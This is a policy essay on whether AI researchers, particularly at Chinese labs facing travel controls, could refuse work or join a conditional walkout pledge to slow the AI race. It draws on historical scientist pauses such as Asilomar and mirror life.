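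Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, interpret the regulation narrowly. They say officials can't ban someone from leaving solely because of their job or employer, and that the regulation doesn't create a general system of exit permits. China's internet regulator also said the rules were not aimed at ordinary travelers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026). But the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) objected in its weekly brief that officials can, without involving a court, bringing charges or allowing a defense, ban people from leaving for things they did abroad.

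Quitting does not in itself break export rules, but a researcher who leaves DeepSeek for a foreign laboratory might break them if officials decide that what the researcher knows is controlled technology. Song and Guan advise companies to review such moves in advance, and they list conversations among the ways that technology might illegally leave the country. The rules therefore threaten researchers who want to continue their work abroad much more than those who want to give it up.

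### What officials have reportedly done

Journalists have described controls that go further than Song and Guan's reading of the regulation. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed approval for any trip abroad. Officials chose people for their importance to the country, not just for their rank or employer. In effect, the government seems to be making its own list of critical staff, though Bloomberg couldn't establish how many people were on it.

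黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, relays a second Bloomberg report that by September the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips. It wasn't clear whether this applied to the families of everyone on the list, but officials planned to add more people over time.

Reports differ on whether private companies hold employees' passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says private companies, beginning with DeepSeek, have asked top researchers to hand over their passports. Bloomberg describes this practice only at state-owned enterprises. Most of these accounts rely on anonymous sources, and neither the companies nor the industry ministry answered Bloomberg's questions.

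The case of Manus, an AI startup, is better documented because reports name the people involved. Manus moved its office from Beijing to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for $2 billion. In March 2026, China's economic planning agency summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they couldn't leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The government blocked the sale in April. Fortune (2026) notes that Beijing routinely stops people from leaving when it may investigate them. The Soviet government stopped Pyotr Kapitsa from leaving in much the same way.

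Officials appear to have designed these controls to keep technology from reaching the United States, not to stop people from quitting. No report describes the government forcing a private AI researcher to stay in a job. But the controls make refusal riskier, because researchers who can't emigrate must keep living under the government whose program they abandoned. Restricting families adds to the pressure, since a researcher who might accept the consequences personally may not accept them for a spouse or child.

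### Organizing at work

Chinese workers can't legally form an independent union, because every union must belong to the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Communist Party controls. The constitution has not included a right to strike since 1982. Strikes still happen, and China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong group that tracked them, counted about 1,500 collective protests by workers in 2024, mostly over unpaid wages. The authorities often tolerate a short dispute at a single workplace but are much harsher on organizing that spreads. In 2018 workers at Jasic Technology, a welding equipment maker in Shenzhen, tried to form their own union. Police detained them and then dozens of supporters, including students from elite universities who had traveled to help. Officials would probably see a pledge among researchers at several AI companies as more like the Jasic campaign than a wage dispute.

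The party also has branches inside companies. Its charter calls for one wherever an organization has at least three party members, and Chinese law requires companies to support the branch's activities. Alibaba has had a party committee for many years. Little public evidence exists about what such committees do in AI laboratories, and many may mainly hold study sessions. Still, an employee who wanted to ask colleagues whether they would refuse would have to consider which of them might report the conversation.

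The largest protest by Chinese technology workers was about long hours. In March 2019 an anonymous programmer set up a page called 996.ICU on GitHub, an American site where programmers share code. The name referred to working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week and ending up in intensive care. More than 200,000 users endorsed the page within weeks, and contributors used it to list companies that demanded such hours. Supporters also wrote a software license that barred companies that broke labor laws from using a programmer's code. Web browsers made by several Chinese companies blocked the page, but the government couldn't easily block all of GitHub, because Chinese programmers depend on it. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, kept the page up, and some of its employees signed a letter in support.

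The protest won a change in official policy but probably did little to shorten working hours. Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, called the long hours a blessing, while state newspapers criticized companies for imposing them. In 2021 China's highest court and its labor ministry declared the 996 schedule illegal, and ByteDance and Kuaishou, two video companies, stopped requiring staff to work every other weekend. Many companies still expected long hours. By official figures, the average working week at Chinese enterprises rose from about 47 hours in 2019 to about 49 in 2023, though these figures cover all industries, not just technology.

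Few people withheld labor for 996.ICU, since they could endorse it anonymously and go back to work. They also asked for something they were already entitled to under labor law, at a time when the government was turning against the technology giants for its own reasons. Researchers who wanted to slow AI, by contrast, would be opposing a national priority. The protest shows that Chinese engineers can find one another and complain in large numbers when they have a foreign website to use, but not that they could stop a project.

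### Looking for refusals

Some important people have left Chinese AI companies, but none is known to have left in protest. Lin Junyang, the technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, announced his resignation in March 2026, and press reports linked it to a reorganization of his team. Others have moved to rival Chinese companies or started their own. The motives of emigrants are hard to determine, because someone who takes a job in California may want more money, better chips, political freedom, or all of these.

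Some Chinese scientists speak publicly about the dangers of AI. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, both signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Both are eminent figures at Tsinghua University in Beijing and do not train models for companies like DeepSeek or Alibaba. Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, came closer to criticizing his own industry when he told a conference in November 2025 that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He warned that AI might eventually take over most human work, but he kept working on it.

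The clearest example of a Chinese AI researcher refusing over military use involves a foreign university. In 2018 Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University publicly joined more than 50 scientists from around the world in a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a laboratory with an arms company. They ended the boycott within days, after KAIST promised not to develop autonomous weapons. Boycotting a Chinese university would have been far more dangerous for Zhou, and there is no record of a comparable boycott of one by Chinese scientists.

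The lack of open refusals is weak evidence of what Chinese researchers think, because silence is almost no evidence of consent where speaking out is dangerous. Suppose that 20 people in a laboratory of 200 object to the work, and that each independently has a 1 percent chance of saying so in public. The chance that none of them speaks is 82 percent (0.99²⁰). Even if half the laboratory objected, there would be a 37 percent chance that nobody spoke (0.99¹⁰⁰). In a country where speaking was safe enough that each objector had a 20 percent chance of doing so, all 20 would stay silent only about 1 percent of the time, so silence would be strong evidence of consent.

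People may also hide their views in surveys. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Carter, Carter and Schick found that more than 90 percent of respondents expressed support for the party when asked directly. They then used a list experiment, in which people say only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones. Measured this way, support was between 50 and 70 percent. Many respondents had apparently hidden their views, but at least half of all respondents may have sincerely supported the party, so it would be wrong to assume that silent researchers are either secret dissidents or content. No published survey seems to have used this method on staff at China's leading AI companies.

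A researcher could also disclose a danger instead of refusing to work. In 2003 Jiang Yanyong, a military surgeon in Beijing, told foreign journalists that officials were hiding cases of SARS. Within two weeks the government admitted to many more cases and dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor. Jiang succeeded because the disease was already spreading abroad and reporters could check his figures at hospitals. A warning about an unreleased AI model would be harder to verify. The authorities detained Jiang for several weeks the following year, after he criticized the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square.

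### Would they want to refuse?

Most researchers at China's leading AI companies probably want to do the work. The country's technology companies pay well by local standards, and researchers no longer have to go to America to work on a leading model. *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (Ma, The News International, 2026) calls the AI industry built by companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot "formidable". DeepSeek also publishes much of its research, so its staff can build an international reputation from Hangzhou.

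Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions may have given Chinese researchers another motive by wounding their national pride, as Hymans thought Israel's air raid had done in Iraq. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on chips, and that China had to stop merely following others. But Liang had a company to promote, and his employees may care more about solving hard problems than about beating America.

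Many Chinese researchers have also felt unwelcome in the United States. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. It led to charges against several academics of Chinese descent, but many of the charges later collapsed. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) found that 72 percent didn't feel safe as researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. More recently, the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, while China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

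This hostility can turn a potential refuser into a willing recruit. In the 1950s the American government suspected Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California, of being a communist and confined him to the Los Angeles area for five years. It then let him go to China, where he led the missile program. In 2025 Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind and wrote that one major reason was Anthropic's description of China as an adversarial nation. His departure was a refusal to work for an AI company, but the objection behind it would hardly lead him to refuse work at a Chinese one.

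Concern about the technology itself might still lead some people to refuse. But a DeepSeek employee who worries about superintelligence can reasonably think that American labs are closer to building it and that quitting would do little to prevent it. Researchers at the leading companies can't justify staying as easily on those grounds.

### What quiet refusal could do

The easiest way to refuse is never to join an AI lab, because a gifted graduate can go into finance or video games without explaining why. But people who never join are also the easiest to replace. According to 凤凰网, China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States, and has about 51,000 active AI researchers. If DeepSeek's first choice for a job declined, the company would probably lose little as long as its second choice was nearly as good.

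A company loses more when a researcher changes fields, because that person has already learned how to train its models. Chinese employers can bar senior technical staff from joining a competitor for up to two years if they pay compensation, but this would not deter someone who wanted to leave AI. Officials might continue to restrict a former researcher's travel, since that person would still know the company's secrets.

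Some researchers could stay in their jobs but put in less effort. Chinese office workers call slacking off "touching fish", and in 2021 many young people began using "lying flat" to mean giving up on ambition. Both terms are about exhaustion and poor prospects more than conscience, and neither is evidence about AI laboratories. Low effort is hard to detect and therefore hard to punish, but it is difficult to keep up for years among colleagues who love the work.

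The simple delay model gives a rough comparison for a 24-month project, with the exponent for labor at 0.5. The size of each refusal is a guess:

| Form of refusal | Assumed loss | Length of project |
|---|---|---|
| Not joining | A fifth of critical posts go to people who do 90% as much | 24.2 months |
| Changing fields | A tenth of critical staff leave, and managers replace half their work | 24.6 months |
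| Low effort | A fifth of critical staff do a quarter less | 24.6 months |
| Leaving the country | 5 of 31 core researchers leave, and managers replace half their work | 25.0 months |

These delays apply to one company, and China has several that could take the lead. The delays would be shorter if the company were waiting mainly for chips, as Chinese laboratories often are. But scarce chips can also make good researchers more valuable. DeepSeek became famous partly for methods that reduced the computing power its models needed. If only a few people can find such methods, losing those people would delay the company far longer than the table shows.

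Leaving the country could therefore do the most damage, but it is also the form of refusal the government has done most to prevent. The travel controls may partly defeat their own purpose. Bloomberg points out that they may force ambitious engineers to choose between staying and going abroad early in their careers, before they are important enough for officials to restrict them. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) cites an analyst in Singapore who instead expects elite researchers to keep moving while students and mid-career engineers find it harder, but the reported restrictions on elite staff make that doubtful for China. If Bloomberg is right, China would lose some of its future critical staff without anyone recording a refusal, and many of them would build frontier AI elsewhere.

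## Would refusal in one country only hand the lead to another?

American AI researchers can refuse openly at much less risk than Chinese ones, so a campaign of refusal would probably slow the United States more than China. Officials in Washington already object to any slowdown on these grounds. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States couldn't stop "because the Chinese won't pause," as Axios reported. Applied to refusal, the full objection runs like this:

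1. The researchers who refuse are more scrupulous than those who stay.
2. Their employers replace them with less scrupulous people.
3. Rivals abroad keep working.
4. Refusal therefore leaves the technology in worse hands.

This objection combines two harms, a less scrupulous staff and a lead lost to a foreign rival, but they can't both be large. If a company easily replaces the people who leave, its staff become less scrupulous, but it hardly slows down and so won't lose its lead. If it can't replace them, it may fall behind, but then the refusers have restrained it.

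### Who leaves and who stays

Whether people quit is a poor guide to whether they have moral concerns about their work. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems act as intended, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. Hubinger thought there was a greater than 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. But Hubinger stayed at the company and believed it was trying its best.

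A company can lose many of its internal critics through resignations even if its work barely slows. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers are seriously worried about its work. Ten of them quit, and the company hires ten replacements, only one of whom is worried, because people who share their worries rarely apply. The number of worried researchers falls from 30 to 21, while the company works about as fast as before.

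Workers who quit on principle may take their concerns to a competitor. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned and said that safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI broke up the team, and Leike went to Anthropic to work on similar problems.

Staying has drawbacks too. Leo Szilard and his colleagues stayed on the Manhattan Project, which let them petition Truman as insiders, but they also helped build the bomb, and their petition didn't stop its use. A worried researcher does more good by staying than by leaving only if they can change something a replacement wouldn't.

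### Would a rival take the lead?

An American company's closest rivals are mostly other American companies. A commenter on *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*, the conditional pledge proposal, used an index of AI capability to estimate how far apart these companies are. The best model then scored 160, Meta's best 155 and xAI's 154, and the leading models were gaining about 13.6 points a year. At that rate, a gap of five or six points is four or five months of progress. Allowing for release dates, the commenter put the companies they trusted least two to five months behind. These scores predate GPT-6, so the gaps may have changed.

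If the leader were five months ahead and stopped work completely while its rival kept up its pace, the rival would catch up in five months. A three-month halt would leave the leader two months ahead, and a year-long halt would leave it seven months behind. The world's most advanced AI would stop improving only until the rival caught up, so a halt by the leader alone can't delay the frontier by much more than the length of its lead.

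The delay could be somewhat longer if the rival learns from the leader's work. Companies that are behind study the leader's products and publications, and some train their models on the leader's output. Nobody has measured how much this speeds them up, but if a rival worked at 70 percent of its usual pace when it had nothing new to copy, it would need about seven months to close a five-month gap. A slower leader might also reduce the pressure on the rival's managers to cut corners, or it might tempt them to work harder because they could now win.

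Most walkouts would only slow a company. Under the earlier estimate for late 2026, a laboratory that lost 15 percent of its human research labor would finish a two-year project about a month late, which wouldn't erase a five-month lead. The race objection therefore applies mainly to walkouts much larger than any AI researchers have attempted.

### Do rivals ever stop?

History gives little reason to expect a government to stop because scientists in another country did. A rival may not believe the restraint is real. Soviet physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb when American advisers argued against building one, and Andrei Sakharov later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, but the Soviet Union then expanded its own, and insiders such as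 Ken Alibek thought the Americans had never stopped.

A rival that keeps going when others stop doesn't necessarily gain an advantage. The Soviet Union gained no obvious advantage over the United States from its biological weapons. Rivals can also be much further behind than people fear, as Germany was when Allied scientists were racing to build the atomic bomb first.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI race as a game in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither would keep a promise to slow down unless someone enforced it. But if both governments thought racing would probably produce AI that nobody could control, neither would want to race once it was sure the other had stopped.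 Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and in this game reliable assurances can be enough to get both sides to stop. Which game the United States and China are playing depends partly on how dangerous their leaders think AI is, and refusal by technical workers might change their minds.

### When a delay is worth the risk

Delay has value if people use the time to make AI safer, but it also gives less careful developers a chance to catch up. Suppose a careful developer would have a 10 percent chance of losing control of the first superintelligent AI, a careless one would have a 20 percent chance, and the careful one is 80 percent likely to build it first. The overall risk is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 percent.

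Now suppose a delay gives safety researchers time to cut both developers' risks by three percentage points, to 7 and 17 percent. If *y* is the careless developer's chance of getting there first after the delay, the overall risk is 7 + 10*y* percent. This is lower than the 12 percent risk without the delay, so the delay is worth it, unless it raises the careless developer's chance from 20 percent to 50 or more. If the researchers cut each risk by only one point, that limit falls to 30 percent.

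These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows what the two sides need to argue about. It leaves out the possibility that a government keeps perfect control of its AI and uses it to oppress people. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would make this outcome much more likely will accept less delay. The calculation also assumes that safety researchers keep working, so a walkout that included them could lose much of its benefit.

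Refusal can also matter without delaying AI development. The pledge proposal suggests that the public may think the risks are modest because the people who know the technology best keep working on it. A researcher who gives up a salary to stop is evidence against that view. This reply to the race objection doesn't require any country to fall behind, but it depends on a government that will listen.

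### A promise that binds only if others sign

The conditional pledge would commit each signer to stop working on AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at each frontier laboratory signed. The proposal does not specify either number. It tentatively lists seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Organizers would first survey employees at these companies about which version, if any, they would accept. They would then verify each signer's employment and keep the names confidential unless the pledge took effect.

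A simple calculation shows the appeal. Let *b* be the value a researcher places on a successful walkout and *c* the personal cost of taking part. Let *p* be the chance that the researcher's signature decides the outcome, and *q* the chance that the threshold is met if they sign. In an unconditional walkout the researcher pays the cost whatever the others do, so joining is worth it only if

*pb* > *c*

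Under the conditional pledge they pay only if the threshold is met, so signing is worth it if

*pb* > *qc*

With *b* = 100, *c* = 1, *p* = 0.005 and *q* = 0.2, the expected benefit is 0.5. The expected cost is 1 for the unconditional walkout and 0.2 for the conditional one, so the researcher should join only the conditional one.

This calculation assumes that the walkout would achieve something valuable. If rivals took over the work, *b* might be far below 100, and if it were below 40, even the conditional pledge would not be worth signing. The calculation also assumes that one signature has the same chance of being decisive in both cases, and that signing does workers no harm unless the threshold is met. If employers could identify signers, some would be punished even if no walkout took place. With these numbers, and a punishment as harmful to the worker as walking out, signing stops being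 worthwhile once the chance of being exposed when a pledge fails exceeds 37.5 percent.

Finally, the calculation assumes that signers keep their word. The pledge removes the fear of going first, but signers would still be tempted to go back to work early, because each one who did would avoid the consequences of staying out and weaken the walkout only slightly. Publishing the names would make going back embarrassing, but nobody could force signers to stay out.

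Visas are another obstacle. The proposal cites an estimate that about two-thirds of top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad. Those on temporary visas could have to leave the country if they lost their jobs in a walkout of several months. Organizers would also have to verify, without alerting employers, that signers worked at the laboratories. According to the proposal, authenticating a work email address probably carries some risk.

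Including China may be the hardest part. Because every company must reach the threshold, a shortfall at any one would block the walkout. If each of the seven had an independent 80 percent chance of reaching it, the chance that all would succeed would be 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent. If the chance at Alibaba and DeepSeek were only 10 percent each, the overall chance would fall to about 0.3 percent. Even that may be too high, since the Chinese government already restricts leading researchers' travel. Leaving out the Chinese companies would raise the chance to about 33 percent, but the pledge would no longer address the objection that China won't stop.

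In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed an agreement between companies rather than employees. When a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work, and other developers would pause related work. They would resume once they had met safety requirements, whereas the pledge would end after a fixed time even if nobody had fixed anything. Managers can enforce a pause within their companies, but they have more money to lose than employees do by agreeing to one.

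### When biologists stopped

The pledge's author took the idea partly from biologists who agreed not to create mirror life. Biologists had also paused some genetic engineering fifty years earlier, after one of them changed his mind about his own work. In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a virus suspected of causing cancer into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. He at first dismissed a colleague's concerns, then dropped the experiment a few months later, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025).

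In July 1974 Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that someone might accidentally make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists agreed to resume the research under strict guidelines.

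Many scientists protested against the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* and Berg's *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) both describe it as "universally observed". Nobody inspected the laboratories, so this can only mean that nobody is known to have broken it.

Researchers paused some experiments for about seven months. Berg thought that in return they had won the public's trust and avoided restrictive laws. *Trust in Science* quotes his admission that they had feared "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology. Support for the pause later faded. In *The Doomsday Organism*, Zadeh recounts that James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to criticize delaying research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers".

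Any laboratory with the right skills could have broken the pause, but governments were the greater danger. The Soviet Union was building up its secret biological weapons program in the same years, and Western scientists could not tell whether its researchers were observing the pause. The Asilomar conference was also poorly placed to consider such programs. Cobb points out that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, wasn't there.

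Mirror life would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating it in a paper titled *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They feared that immune systems might not recognize mirror bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and crops. One of the scientists, the University of Minnesota biochemist Kate Adamala, had been on a team that won about $4 million in 2019 to work on mirror life. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for rules to prevent its creation, according to Zadeh.

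They gave up the goal of making mirror bacteria, which most experts think are ten to thirty years away. BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* reports that no group is known to be trying to make them. Researchers can still make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

The disagreement is about how close research should come to creating mirror life. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has been trying since 2016 to build a simplified mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machinery that makes proteins in cells. Some scientists think this would bring mirror life much closer. In a Nature commentary, Zhu (2025) replied that mirror organisms were far beyond present science and that limits on basic research would be premature. Zhu supports a voluntary commitment not to create anything dangerous, and would reconsider the rules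 once someone had assembled an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts.

Zhu hasn't broken any agreement, but the dispute shows that a scientist who doubts the danger could break a future one in good conscience. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that there wasn't strong evidence that mirror bacteria would evade immune systems.

The organizers rely on more than conscience. In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) urged funders to refuse such projects and warned that researchers might otherwise find someone else to pay. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal money for dangerous research, including the creation of mirror organisms, but did not ban privately funded work. Research may also continue despite a funding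 ban. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London, told Zadeh that many studies appeared as soon as American officials lifted a three-year pause on risky virus research in 2017, which suggested that work had continued during the pause.

### When governments and companies want the product

These agreements were easier for biologists because few powerful people wanted what the biologists gave up. Cuéllar and colleagues contrast mirror bacteria, which seem to have few benefits, with nuclear weapons, which gave countries a strategic advantage. They estimate that a concerted effort to make mirror bacteria sooner might cost $500 million to $1 billion, and nobody is known to be offering the money. AI companies spend many times that amount on computing because they expect customers and governments to pay for the results.

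Recombinant DNA became very profitable, but mostly after the pause. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, naming two of the letter's signers as inventors, and one of them helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In 2004 Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work for newer disputes, partly because economic self-interest had become more important. By July 2026 about 40 percent of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios. Many of the researchers who would be expected to stop work under a pledge also own shares in their employers.

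Useful and dangerous work are also harder to separate in AI than in mirror-life research. Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists who warned about mirror life, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the opposite. Biologists can therefore give up work on the bacteria and continue studying the molecules. In AI, the same improvement may help a model both find new drugs and break into computer networks.

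### What refusal could add to a treaty

Governments can restrain rival companies in ways that the companies' employees can't. Fortune (2026) reported that the laboratories whose staff signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted neutral, government-backed rules that applied to everyone at once, with a way to verify any slowdown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips.

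Refusal could help bring about such an agreement by persuading governments that the danger is real. A temporary walkout could also give negotiators some time, though probably not much. Refusal would be easier to defend once an agreement existed, because a researcher who declined to work on a forbidden training run would be upholding a national commitment rather than obstructing an elected government.

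Researchers could also report violations. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project, later argued that a treaty banning nuclear weapons should give citizens the right and the duty to expose cheating. Vladimir Pasechnik's account of the Soviet biological weapons program led to foreign inspections. But such reports would come more readily from the United States than from China. An agreement that relied on them would expose American cheating more often than Chinese cheating, so American officials would have good reason to reject it.

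A government can't verify an agreement by watching who refuses to work, because that doesn't show what everyone else is doing. If 500 researchers left a Chinese laboratory, officials might replace them, move the project to a secret site or give more of the work to AI agents. If nobody left or complained, the laboratory might be keeping the agreement, or its staff might be too afraid to object. The pact that Heisenberg later said he had raised with Bohr in 1941 would have had the same weakness, since physicists on each side couldn't have checked what those on the other were doing. Inspectors would need evidence that doesn't depend on a rival's employees, such as chip shipment records and measurements of data centers' electricity use.
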